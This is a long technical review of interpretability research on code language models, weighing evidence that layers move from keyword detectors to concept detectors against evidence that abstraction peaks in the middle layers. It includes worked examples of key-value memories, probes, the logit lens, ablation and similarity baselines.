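# From keywords to concepts across the layers of code models

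## What the layers of a code model do, and how they are read

A code language model is a neural network that takes in program text and predicts the text that follows. Most programmers know these models as the completion tools in their editors. Nearly all are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers, around 30 in a mid-sized model. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve the predictions, but nobody specifies what each layer should do, so researchers have to measure a layer after training to learn what it responds to.

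Researchers disagree about which layers of a code model respond to abstract properties of code. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* that early layers respond mainly to keywords and later layers to more abstract properties. Others find those properties in the middle layers, or at depths that vary between models. The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things inside the model and do not all define a concept the same way.

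### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the Python line `for x in items:` into tokens, most likely `for`, `x`, `in`, `items` and the colon. Python's reserved words nearly always stay whole in this step. *Compressed code* (2026) reports that 34 of the 35 (97.1%) have their own entry in the vocabularies of Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama. A unit inside the model can therefore respond to the keyword `for` by responding to one token.

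The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, the two models that Haider and colleagues studied, each vector has 2,560 entries. The line is now a row of five vectors, one per position, and every layer changes them in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the transformer, describe it as a loop. For a given position, the model goes through that position and every earlier one, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted and transformed copy of each vector to the given position's vector. In the example, only attention can bring information about the `for` at the start of the line to the colon's position, which distinguishes this colon from one that closes an `if` line or sits inside a slice such as `a[1:3]`. Information flows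 only from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). Some researchers record activity only at that position.

The second step, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already in place. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the update in two lines, here with simpler symbols and without the rescaling that real models apply before each step:

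x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FF(x_mid)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, what layer 2 added can still be there at layer 30, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After `for x in items:`, a line break should be much more probable than any other token.

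### Keys and values

Earlier research on the inner workings of code models looked mostly at attention. Haider and colleagues turned instead to the feed-forward step, which holds about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the vector at one position, and K and V are two tables of numbers with the same number of rows. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The product x·Kᵀ gives one number per key, which is large when x points the same way as the key. In the simplest case, the function f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The layer uses the resulting numbers as weights to add up the values. Each key therefore acts as a pattern matcher, and its value is what the layer adds to its output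 when the pattern matches.

An example with vectors of two numbers shows the whole operation. Suppose the first number is high when the line started with `for`, and the second is high when the line has just reached a colon. The numbers in real vectors do not have such clearly separate meanings. Let x = (2, 1) at the end of the example line, and suppose the layer has three keys.

| Key | What it matches | x·key | After f | Value | Contribution |
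|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | `for` and a colon | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | a colon without `for` | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | `for` | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The contributions add up to (1, 2), which moves the residual stream from (2, 1) to (3, 3). The second value is the largest of the three but has no effect, because its key did not match.

A real layer does the same with many more rows. CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder each have 32 layers with 10,240 keys per layer, for a total of 327,680 keys each. A single key usually has little effect on its own. In the 16-layer model of English text that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer.

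Many newer models use a version of f that seldom gives exactly zero, so nearly every unit is slightly active on every input and the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried three for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. At 0.001 practically every unit counted as active, and a difference between constructs appeared only at 0.5. Studies also define "neuron" differently. Haider and colleagues measure keys, and Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, likewise define a neuron as one row of weights with one number as its output. Wilam instead counts each entry of the vector that the feed-forward layer writes back, which mixes the contributions of thousands of keys. Neuron counts from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

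### Token, tree and meaning

Two pieces of code can resemble each other at three levels. The lexical level concerns the tokens, such as whether the text contains `for`. The syntactic level concerns the constructs, which a parser represents as nodes in a syntax tree. For the example line, Python's own parser produces a node of type `For`, with fields for the loop variable, the object looped over and the body. The semantic level concerns what the code does or is about, such as iteration, which stays the same however the programmer writes it.

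The levels come apart in ordinary code:

| Fragment | Token `for` | `For` node | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for x in items: print(x)` | yes | yes | yes |
| `[print(x) for x in items]` | yes | no (a list comprehension) | yes |
| `while items: print(items.pop(0))` | no | no (a `While` node) | yes |
| `msg = "wait for it"` | yes | no | no |

A unit that is active on the first fragment could be responding to any of the three, and only the other rows can show which. Some constructs have no keyword. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) lists 43 types of Python node, of which 19 lack a keyword, including assignment, comparison and the function call. These constructs still leave traces in the text, such as the parentheses of a call or the equals sign of an assignment.

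"Concept" covers everything above the lexical level, but the studies define it differently. Wilam's inventory for Python combines the 43 node types with 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `list`. Haider and colleagues include topics that have no node, such as images or time. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, look for what programs in different languages share when they solve the same problem. Because the definitions differ, two studies could place "concepts" at different depths of the same model and both be right.

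Code suits this kind of research better than English does. Geva and colleagues needed graduate students to judge whether a pattern in a set of sentences was shallow or semantic, with one annotator per key. In code, a parser identifies exactly which constructs are present. Wilam used Python's parser to confirm that each test prompt contained its construct and that each control prompt, which had only the keyword, did not. A programmer can also rename every variable in a function without changing what the function does. Yin and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, then ran the original unit tests and kept only the functions that still passed. Hardly any word in an English sentence can be replaced with a random string without losing the meaning.

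A parser guarantees only the syntactic construct, and unit tests guarantee behaviour only on the inputs tested. A person still has to judge whether a set of code fragments is "about images".

### Ways of reading a layer

Trigger examples are the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, ranks the inputs by how strongly they activate each key, and looks for what the top ones have in common (Haider and colleagues kept the top 50). Geva and colleagues print one full list, in which 21 of the 25 top inputs for a key in layer 5 end in the word "press". Some concern pressing a button and others concern journalists, so the key responds mostly to the word, although the annotator also marked a news theme in four of the inputs. The method is good at suggesting what a unit responds to, but it covers only the inputs that activate the unit most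 strongly. The person labeling the unit may also see a theme where a shared token would explain the whole pattern. Some units are polysemantic, and their top inputs have no common theme.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a property of the input. Yin and colleagues labelled every token in a set of programs with its node type in the syntax tree, trained one linear classifier per layer without changing the model, and measured accuracy on tokens held back from training. They chose a linear classifier because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it, a warning that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats for probes in general. Accuracy can also be too uniform to single out any layer,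 as in Wilam's Qwen study, where probes distinguished Python constructs from their bare keywords with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers.

Similarity between representations needs no labels. The researcher takes two programs that ought to count as the same, averages the token vectors of each at a given layer, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two averages a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

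The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it stays high after the variables are renamed, the layer's activity depends little on variable names. It may still depend on keywords, which Yin and colleagues left in place. A high cosine also means little without a baseline, because unrelated programs can have similar vectors. To address this, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) first subtracts the average vector, and compares pairs of programs that solve the same problem in two languages against randomly mismatched pairs.

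The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction on the assumption that the remaining layers add nothing. In the worked example, suppose the vocabulary consists of a line break with the vector (1, 1) and a colon with the vector (1, −1). Before the feed-forward step, the scores are 3 and 1, which gives the line break a probability of 88%. Afterwards they are 6 and 0, and the probability is 99.8%. The lens shows how far the model has got in predicting the next token, but it is a poor guide to what a layer has recognised in the input, since a layer may detect the loop even when the next token is only a line break. Geva and colleagues also suspected that early layers encode information differently from the output, in which case a meaningless reading there could come from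 the lens. The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) lists among the alternatives, tries to correct for this with a separate trained conversion for each layer.

Ablation is the only method here that intervenes in the model's computation. The researcher sets chosen units to zero and observes what the model then gets wrong. In the worked example, switching off the first key leaves the residual stream at (3, 0). The line break and the colon then both score 3, and the probability of the line break drops from 99.8% to 50%, which is direct evidence that the key mattered for this prediction. In a real model, removing almost any units does some damage, so the experiment needs a control. Yin and colleagues switched off 4,656 units of Llama-3.1-8B that they had identified as specific to Python, and the share of Python problems that the model solved within three attempts fell from 46.3% to 7.9%. With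 4,656 random units off, it fell to 37.8%. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that the selected units matter more for Python than random ones. Polysemantic units make the results harder to interpret, because switching them off also disturbs unrelated predictions. An ablation with no effect proves little if other units can do the same work.

### Relative depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so "layer 19" does not mean much by itself. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 19 has a relative depth of 0.68 in a model with 28 layers and 0.59 in one with 32. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* uses the layer with a relative depth nearest to 0.5 to represent the middle of each network.

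Haider and colleagues count layers from 1, whereas Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* numbers the eight layers of a small model from 0 to 7. Its "layer 5" is therefore the sixth layer, at a relative depth of 0.75. Mistaking it for the fifth would give 0.63. In a 32-layer model, the same mistake changes the relative depth by only 0.03. Even with the numbering right, two models may do quite different things at the same relative depth.

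## The case that keywords come first and concepts last

The idea that layers progress from keywords to concepts comes from research on English, where researchers using several methods had found roughly that order before Haider and colleagues looked for it in code. We should also expect concept detectors to become more common with depth, because each later layer works on vectors that already contain the results of the layers before it. At the first layer, the vector at each position holds little more than the token itself and whatever one attention step has added from earlier positions. A key can easily match `for` there, but to match a loop however the programmer writes it, a key needs information from several tokens, which the model has to combine first.

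### Keys in a model of English

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They randomly sampled 10 keys from each layer, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. For each key, they collected the top 25 trigger examples from the training data, treating every prefix of a sentence as a separate input.

Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 sentence openings. They described each pattern and marked it as "shallow", such as a repeated word sequence, or "semantic", such as a repeated topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the openings.

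A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", so it combined a word with a topic. A key in layer 13 responded to text that broke off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". One in layer 16 responded to passages that were all about television shows but shared no obvious wording. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, which puts the change at a relative depth of about 0.6.

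Because these labels depend on human judgement, Geva and colleagues also ran a test without human labelling. They took 100 random keys per layer, deleted the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 triggers, and measured how much the key's activity changed. A key that matches the last word should lose most of its activity when that word is deleted, while a key that matches a topic should still respond to the rest of the sentence. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with the labels. This is good evidence that upper keys depend less on the final word, but weaker evidence that they respond to meaning, because a key could also depend on a combination of particular words earlier in the sentence.

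### Word groupings in BERT and its relatives

Two studies from 2022 found a similar order without examining keys. They used BERT and several related models. BERT is a transformer that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and recorded their vectors at each of BERT's 12 layers. At each layer, they grouped similar vectors into 1,000 clusters. They then compared the clusters with ready-made categories, such as parts of speech or shared letter sequences, and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category.

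Clusters of words that share a letter sequence were most common among the input vectors, before the first layer, and became steadily rarer with depth. At layer 12, only 20 of the 1,000 clusters matched a letter sequence, while 297 matched a part of speech. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to seven 12-layer models. Letter sequences and suffixes were again strongest in the lower layers, and grammatical categories were strongest around layers 8 to 10, at relative depths of 0.67 to 0.83. ALBERT showed much less variation with depth than the other models because it uses the same weights in every layer, which limits how much its layers can specialise.

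Some of the lexical grouping comes from the tokenizer, which splits rare English words into fragments. Models trained on many languages split words more often and also had more clusters based on letter sequences. Code keywords nearly always stay whole, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

Some groupings by meaning also appeared in early layers, which is a more important complication. WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, matched BERT's lower layers better than its upper ones. Dalvi and colleagues found low-layer clusters of words for family relations and for directions in space. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to context, since "aunt" is a family word in any sentence, whereas "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the words around it. On this account, the layers progress from what a token means by itself to what it means in context, not simply from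 form to meaning. A code model's early layers could then contain keys for a family of related words, such as "error", "exception" and "fail", as well as keys for single keywords.

Capitalisation was another exception, since clusters that matched on it became more common with depth. Over 98% of these clusters consisted of names of people, places and organisations, so the model was probably grouping names, which start with capitals.

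Both studies compared layers only through automatic matching. People labelled clusters only from BERT's last layer, and judged 243 of 279 to be meaningful. Across the seven models, 28% to 56% of the clusters matched none of the categories, so the layer-by-layer trends describe only part of what the models group together.

### The same order in code

Haider and colleagues published their study in July 2024, using two models from 2022 with 2.7 billion parameters each. CodeGen-Mono's training began with mostly English text, continued with code in six languages, and ended with Python alone. PolyCoder's training data covered 12 programming languages. The researchers tested CodeGen-Mono on Python and PolyCoder on Python, Go and Java, in five steps:

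1. They collected 5,000 files in each language from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. The Python files alone contain about 1.5 million lines.
2. They collected the top 50 trigger examples for each of the 327,680 keys, over 16 million for one model and language.
3. They searched these triggers with regular expressions (text search patterns) for a particular API, meaning the functions that a library offers to other programs. For numpy, a numerical library that Python programmers usually abbreviate to `np`, they searched for `np.` and kept every key with a match among its triggers. This left 114,020 keys, about 35% of the total.
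4. Within each layer they sorted the remaining keys into five bands, according to how many of the 50 triggers contained the API.
5. They drew five keys at random from each band and read the triggers by hand. Some bands held fewer than five keys, so they read 15 to 25 per layer, or 480 to 800 for each API in each combination of model and language.

The keys that they printed for CodeGen-Mono show the progression most clearly:

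| Layer | Researchers' label | Two of the printed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keyword `frame` | `frame_ab.shape[2]` and `start_frame_num = start_frame` |
| 7 | keyword `assert` | `self.assertIsNone(ret.exception)` and `self.assertEqual(self.buffer.read(), original)` |
| 11 | slicing | `priors[:, 2:])` and `lrs[:, -5:-4, :, :]` |
| 14 | mathematics | `m = np.max(np.abs(covmean.imag))` and `# B - A * W ^2` |
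| 26 | images | `rgb = color.lab2rgb(lab.astype(np.float64))` and `low resolution photo of the {}.` |
| 32 | loss | `g_vggloss *= self.lambda_vgg` and `(l_d_real + l_d_fake).backward()` |

The mathematics key is one of the best examples. One of its triggers is a comment containing a formula, which Python ignores. The comment shares no function or variable name with the numpy calls in the other triggers, so a single keyword cannot explain the pattern. The image key also responded to different kinds of text, a colour conversion and an English phrase about a photo. Haider and colleagues also mention an image key, which they do not print, that was active on an array running from 0 to 255, the usual range of brightness values for a pixel.

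Other labels are less certain. The researchers say the slicing key might only be detecting the colon. Two of the three triggers printed for "loss" fit the label, which means the number that a training program tries to reduce. The third is `math.ceil(math.log(sr_factor,1 / self.scale_factor))`, which the researchers describe as a loss function written out by hand. As printed, the line takes the logarithm of a scaling factor and rounds it up, and nothing in it identifies it as a loss.

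PolyCoder gave a comparable picture in its later layers:

| Layer | Language | Researchers' label | Two of the printed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Java | time | `long start = System.nanoTime();` and `put("nano", System.nanoTime());` |
| 15 | Python | loading and saving | `plt.savefig(f)` and `test_labels = np.load(file_obj)` |
| 21 | Java | internet protocols | `return localInetAddress.getHostAddress();` and `ftpFtpConnection.ftp.changeWorkingDirectory();` |
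| 26 | Go | checks and errors on internet services | `conn, err := net.DialUDP("udp", nil, udpAddr)` and `ConnectionTimeout: s.opts.connectionTimeout,` |
| 30 | Go | comments | `// Invariant: we have a 4-byte match at s, and` and `/* For block sizes below 64 kB, we never need` |
| 31 | Java | loops | `for (Element mb : members) {` and `while (mc.find()) {` |

The layer numbers here come from the paper's tables, which sometimes disagree with its text. In the text, Haider and colleagues place the loop key in layer 32 instead of 31, and a Go key for the string `time.Duration` in layer 14 instead of 15. They also give both 22 and 26 as the layer of a key for training labels. These differences are too small to move a key from the early layers to the late ones.

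As evidence that the later keys respond to concepts, the researchers point out that keywords seldom repeat among a key's triggers. The three calls that trigger the loading and saving key, the third of which is `pickle.dump(data, f)`, have no function name in common. But all three printed triggers for the time key contain `Time`. The loop key covers two different keywords, though it could still be detecting just the words `for` and `while`.

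### A blurred boundary

Haider and colleagues printed 24 keys in these four settings, not counting three polysemantic ones. They gave all five keys from layers 1 to 7 a keyword label. They described 15 of the 16 keys from layers 11 to 32 as something more general than a fixed string, the exception being the `time.Duration` key in layer 15. These are chosen examples, so the counts are not estimates for the whole model, but among them the keyword labels clearly tend to come in earlier layers than the more general ones.

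The remaining three keys are all in layer 8 of PolyCoder. One responded to the keyword `func` in Go and another to `randn`, a random-number function, in Python. The third responded to errors and exceptions in Java, including a call to `log.error`, a message printed through `System.err`, and an `Assert.fail` with a message about a missing exception. Haider and colleagues were not surprised that a key beyond the first few layers captured meaning. But their other keys at about this depth mostly responded to keywords, so they took this one as a sign that the boundary is not clear.

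The Java key could be grouping words by their meaning, much as BERT's lower layers grouped words for family relations. "Error", "err", "fail" and "exception" all suggest something going wrong wherever they appear, so a key could group them without any information about what the program does. If so, the key belongs between the two types, because it responds to more than one keyword but perhaps not to error handling as such. Testing this would require Java code that handles an error without using any of these words.

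The choice of test language could also make it harder to distinguish keys that detect keywords from keys that detect concepts. Each printed list contains triggers from only one language, although PolyCoder uses the same keys for all three. A key that looks like a detector for `func` in Go files might respond to something broader in Java, where `func` is not a keyword.

In these examples the change falls between layers 8 and 11, at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.34, much earlier than the 0.6 in Geva and colleagues' model of English. "Concepts last" is therefore slightly misleading for code, because keyword keys dominate only roughly the first quarter of the layers and more general keys appear throughout the rest. Haider and colleagues go further and say that the models' grasp of concepts deepens all the way to the last layer, but they have no measure of abstraction to show that loss in layer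 32 is more abstract than mathematics in layer 14. The comment key in layer 30 could even rely on a simple cue, the marks `//` and `/*`. The examples are also consistent with a peak in the middle layers, where Yin and colleagues later placed the concepts.

### The choice of keys

Haider and colleagues attribute the keyword finding to a "quantitative analysis". They read at least 15 keys in each layer but do not report, for any layer, how many were keyword keys and how many were concept keys. Without those counts, a reader cannot tell whether the share of keyword keys falls from 90% to 10% between the first layer and the last, or from 60% to 40%.

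Raw counts would also need correcting, because the researchers drew the same number of keys from each band whatever the band's size. To estimate the share of concept keys among all the filtered keys in a layer, one would have to weight each band:

share = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + N₅p₅) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₅)

N₁ is the number of keys in the first band and p₁ is the share of concept keys among those read from it, and so on for the other bands. Suppose that a layer has 3,500 filtered keys, with 3,000 in the lowest band and 500 spread over the other four. If one of the five keys read from the lowest band is a concept key, and four of the five read from each other band are, the raw share is 17 out of 25, or 68%, but the weighted share is 29%.

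The filter selects keys by token, which is awkward for a study of whether keys respond to tokens or to something more general. A key for mathematical code enters the numpy sample only if `np.` appears in its top 50 triggers, and about 65% of all keys never qualified. The researchers applied the same filter at every layer, so although it can distort the mix of keys at each depth, it does not by itself explain why the keys in layer 1 look so different from those in layer 26.

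The search expression may also have been too broad. Haider and colleagues print it as `np.`, and in a regular expression a plain full stop matches any character. If they used it exactly as printed, it would also match `npu` in `input`, a very common name in Python, and some of the 114,020 keys would have nothing to do with numpy.

The printed keys may not have been drawn at random from each layer. Of the 24 keys, 17 have a number of 35 or lower, whereas a random draw from the 10,240 keys in a layer should put only about one in 300 in that range. Perhaps the numbers refer to positions in a filtered list, or perhaps most of the examples came from reading through the first few keys of each layer. Starting at the beginning need not favour any kind of key, because the order of keys within a layer has no meaning, but it would differ from the random draw that the paper describes.

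Haider and colleagues did not use a fully random sample like the one in Geva and colleagues' study. They wanted to find the keys connected with a given API and switch them off, and a random sample would have missed most of them. Switching those keys off lowered accuracy on the API, but they did this in all layers at once, so the result provides little evidence about depth. They also found that early layers seldom agree with the model's final prediction, but that finding concerns the output, not what the keys respond to.

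A random sample would have been a better test of the claim about layers. A fixed rule for labels would also have helped, like the English study's requirement that a pattern occur in at least three of 25 triggers. Neither team reports hiding the layer number from the people who read the triggers. Anyone who expects concepts in layer 26 is more likely to see one there, particularly when either a shared word or a shared topic could serve as the label.

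### Evidence from newer models

Many models newer than CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder calculate a key's activity differently, by multiplying the results of two rows of weights, so it was uncertain whether reading individual keys would still work. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It compared the keys with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a layer's activity into simpler features.

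One test in the study measured how well a few keys or autoencoder features could predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the keys reached an accuracy of 87.6% and the autoencoder features 87.9%. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 82.7% and 84.6%. People who inspected the results by hand also found concepts about as easily among the keys as among the autoencoder's features. Reading keys therefore remains reasonable in newer models. The accuracy figures should be read with some caution, because models with random weights scored 83.7% and 79.8% on the same test. The study does not address whether keyword keys come before concept keys.

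In the closest follow-up for code, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied the BERT cluster method to CodeBERT, UniXcoder and the newer DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They ran 30,000 code snippets through the models and sorted the token vectors into 350 clusters. They found that clusters of tokens that share a prefix, suffix or other letter sequence were most prominent in the lower layers, as in English.

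But these lexical clusters remained in the deeper layers. In layer 12 of CodeBERT, 32.9% of the clusters still matched on a prefix and 30.6% on a suffix. In layer 12 of BERT, Dalvi and colleagues had found that 2% matched on letter sequences in general and 0.5% on suffixes. The two studies used different thresholds and numbers of clusters, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. The way programmers name things may partly explain it. One code cluster contains `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, three variables with the same ending. Sharma and colleagues note that, in deeper layers, such endings tend to occur in clusters that also share a syntactic role.

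Their evidence on keywords is limited because they removed every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and the semicolon. These tokens would otherwise have formed huge clusters. The cutoff probably removed the most common keywords.

Syntax also appeared in earlier layers than in the English models. The match between clusters and syntax-tree categories was highest in the early and middle layers, then levelled off or fell slightly. Syntax probably appeared early because many code tokens have only one syntactic role, so a layer can identify `private` as an access modifier without using the rest of the line. Sharma and colleagues interpret the later decline as a shift towards meaning and the task the model was trained for. The weaker match is compatible with that interpretation, but it does not show whether meaning or the training task replaced syntax.

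## The case that concepts peak in the middle layers

Several studies suggest that abstraction rises through the first part of a code model and falls again before the output. A model writing Python has to output a particular Python token, so its last layers may return to details of the language that matter less in the middle layers. The early layers are mostly lexical under both this view and the view that concepts come last. The two views differ on the last third or so of the layers, where Haider and colleagues found keys for images, loss and loops.

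The main evidence comes from a study by Yin and colleagues, the final version of which appeared in July 2026. They examined the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model with 64. Base versions have not been further trained to follow instructions. The programs came from HumanEval-X, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with solutions and unit tests in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript.

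### Two tests of similarity

If a layer represents what a program does, two programs that do the same thing should have similar vectors there. Yin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The renaming test compares a function with a copy in which random strings of two to seven letters and digits replace the names of local variables, parameters and fields. Keywords and library names stay the same, and the copy still passes the unit tests. For example, `for x in items:` might become `for k7 in q2vd:`.

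The cross-language test compares two solutions to the same problem written in different languages, such as Python and Java. Keywords, punctuation and type declarations also differ between the solutions, so shared text is less likely to explain a high score.

In both tests, the researchers averaged each program's token vectors at every layer, computed the cosine between the two programs' averages, and took the mean over all pairs. Averaging the tokens makes programs of different lengths comparable, but it gives each token very little weight. In a program of 100 tokens, the one operator that turns a minimum into a maximum contributes 1% of the average directly, plus whatever attention has copied from it to later positions.

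In the renaming test, similarity was highest at roughly layers 8 to 15 in Llama and stayed high across layers 31 to 43 in Qwen. In the cross-language test, similarity was at or near its highest in the same layers, although some curves peaked slightly earlier or declined slowly. Similarity then fell gradually towards the output.

### Syntax one token at a time

Yin and colleagues combined these tests with their linear probe, which predicts the type of syntax-tree node a single token belongs to, such as a function definition, a loop or an arithmetic operation. The probe's accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, dropped sharply to a low point near layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovered. The researchers attribute the recovery to the need to produce valid code.

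They define "concept layers" as layers where similarity is high in both tests and a linear classifier can no longer recover fine syntactic detail.

| Model | Layers | Concept layers | Relative depth | Lowest probe accuracy | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8–15 | 0.25–0.47 | near layer 9 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 31–43 | 0.48–0.67 | near layer 36 | 0.56 |

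Relative to each model's depth, the two bands do not overlap, so "the middle" covers a range from a quarter to two-thirds of the way up. Llama's band begins about where more general keys replaced keyword keys in Haider and colleagues' examples, while Qwen's begins much later. The models differ in size and training data, and the study cannot show which difference shifts the band.

The definition needs its second condition because similarity alone does not distinguish a concept layer from a lexical one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity was already fairly high in the early layers, as we should expect from the text alone. Renaming leaves `for`, `in` and the colon in place, so much of the average is the same before the model has processed anything. Programs in different languages also share tokens, such as `return`, parentheses and the equals sign.

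But the second condition also makes part of the conclusion circular. Yin and colleagues report that concept layers retain minimal syntactic detail, but a layer that retained more would not have qualified as a concept layer. In both models, the probe's low point fell inside the band of high similarity, which the definition did not guarantee. The bands cover 8 of 32 layers and 13 of 64, so two low points placed at random would both land inside them about 5% of the time. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the researchers describe the bands as approximate and may have drawn them while looking at all the curves.

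Low accuracy on syntax also does not show that a layer represents meaning instead. A layer that turned every program into almost the same vector would meet both conditions. The researchers' ablations targeted language-specific neurons, so they did not test what the model would lose without the concept layers.

### Syntax in whole trees

The results for the middle layers are quite different when the probe has to recover the whole syntax tree. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tested five models with 6 or 12 layers, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. For every pair of neighbouring tokens, their probe predicts how far up the tree the two branches meet, relative to other pairs, and the type of node where they meet. These predictions, together with labels for some single tokens, are enough to rebuild the tree. The researchers counted a node as correct if it had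 the right type and spanned the right tokens. They then calculated an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing nodes and is 1 for a perfect tree.

For Python, CodeBERT scored 0.75 at layer 5 of 12, and GraphCodeBERT scored the same at layer 4. All five models did best in their middle layers. The probe scored only 0.36 on CodeBERT's input vectors, before any layer had added context, and 0.37 on the best layer of a copy with random weights. The trained layers therefore added much information about syntax, and most of it was available in the middle layers, where Yin and colleagues found the least.

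The results probably differ because the two probes measure different things. The node type of a single token depends largely on which token it is; for example, `for` nearly always belongs to some kind of loop. A classifier can therefore do well in the early layers by recognising tokens, and its accuracy may fall as later layers mix in other information. Rebuilding the tree requires relations between tokens, which the early layers have not yet computed. If this is right, the U-shaped curve mostly reflects how clearly a vector still identifies its own token. The middle layers would then be less lexical, as Yin and colleagues claim, but would still encode syntax.

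The models in *AST-Probe* process code in both directions, unlike Llama and Qwen, so the difference could also come from the type of model. Running both probes on Llama would settle this. Testing the single-token probe on Llama's input vectors, which Yin and colleagues do not report, would also show how much of the accuracy comes from the tokens alone.

### How similar are unrelated programs?

A more basic problem with the similarity tests is that Yin and colleagues do not report how similar unrelated programs are at each layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measured this in three other models by averaging the cosine over 10,000 random pairs of programs per layer. The lowest and highest layers gave averages of 0.74 and 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B, and 0.84 and 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In StarEncoder, a much smaller model that reads in both directions, they gave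 0.94 and 0.98. A cosine of 0.9 between two versions of the same program could therefore be no higher than the cosine between unrelated programs.

Unrelated programs score so high because all the vectors in a layer share a large common component. Suppose a sorting function has the average vector (10, 2) in Python and (10, 1) in Java, and an unrelated function has (10, −3). The cosine is 0.995 between the two sorting functions, but still 0.88 between the Python one and the unrelated function. Subtracting the average of the three vectors, (10, 0), removes the common component and changes the cosines to 1 and −1.

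Length matters too, as Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, showed with a formula. Averaging over more tokens cancels out more of what is particular to each token and leaves the common component. For two unrelated sequences of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is large when the tokens vary a lot compared with the strength of the common component. Mitra and Kumar checked this with random vectors and no model, using values that make ρ about 41. The formula then gives 0.71 for two sequences of 100 vectors, and 0.79 if one of them grows to 333.

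A given pair of programs has the same lengths at every layer, so length alone cannot create a peak in the middle. However, ρ can change from layer to layer, and that could create a peak in raw similarity. If ρ dropped from 41 to 10, the cosine between the two sequences of 100 vectors would rise from 0.71 to 0.91 without any change in what the programs have in common. But in CodeLlama, the similarity of unrelated programs was lowest around the middle layers, which is the opposite of what this explanation requires. If Llama-3.1 behaves like CodeLlama, measuring the missing baseline would strengthen the case for its middle layers.

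Mitra and Kumar also compared solutions in different languages using centered kernel alignment, which does not average the tokens first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.65 for CodeLlama-7B, so some real similarity between languages seems to remain without averaging. But they compared only positions where both programs have the same token, so shared words may account for part of the similarity. They also combined the middle half of the layers into one score, so the result cannot show a peak.

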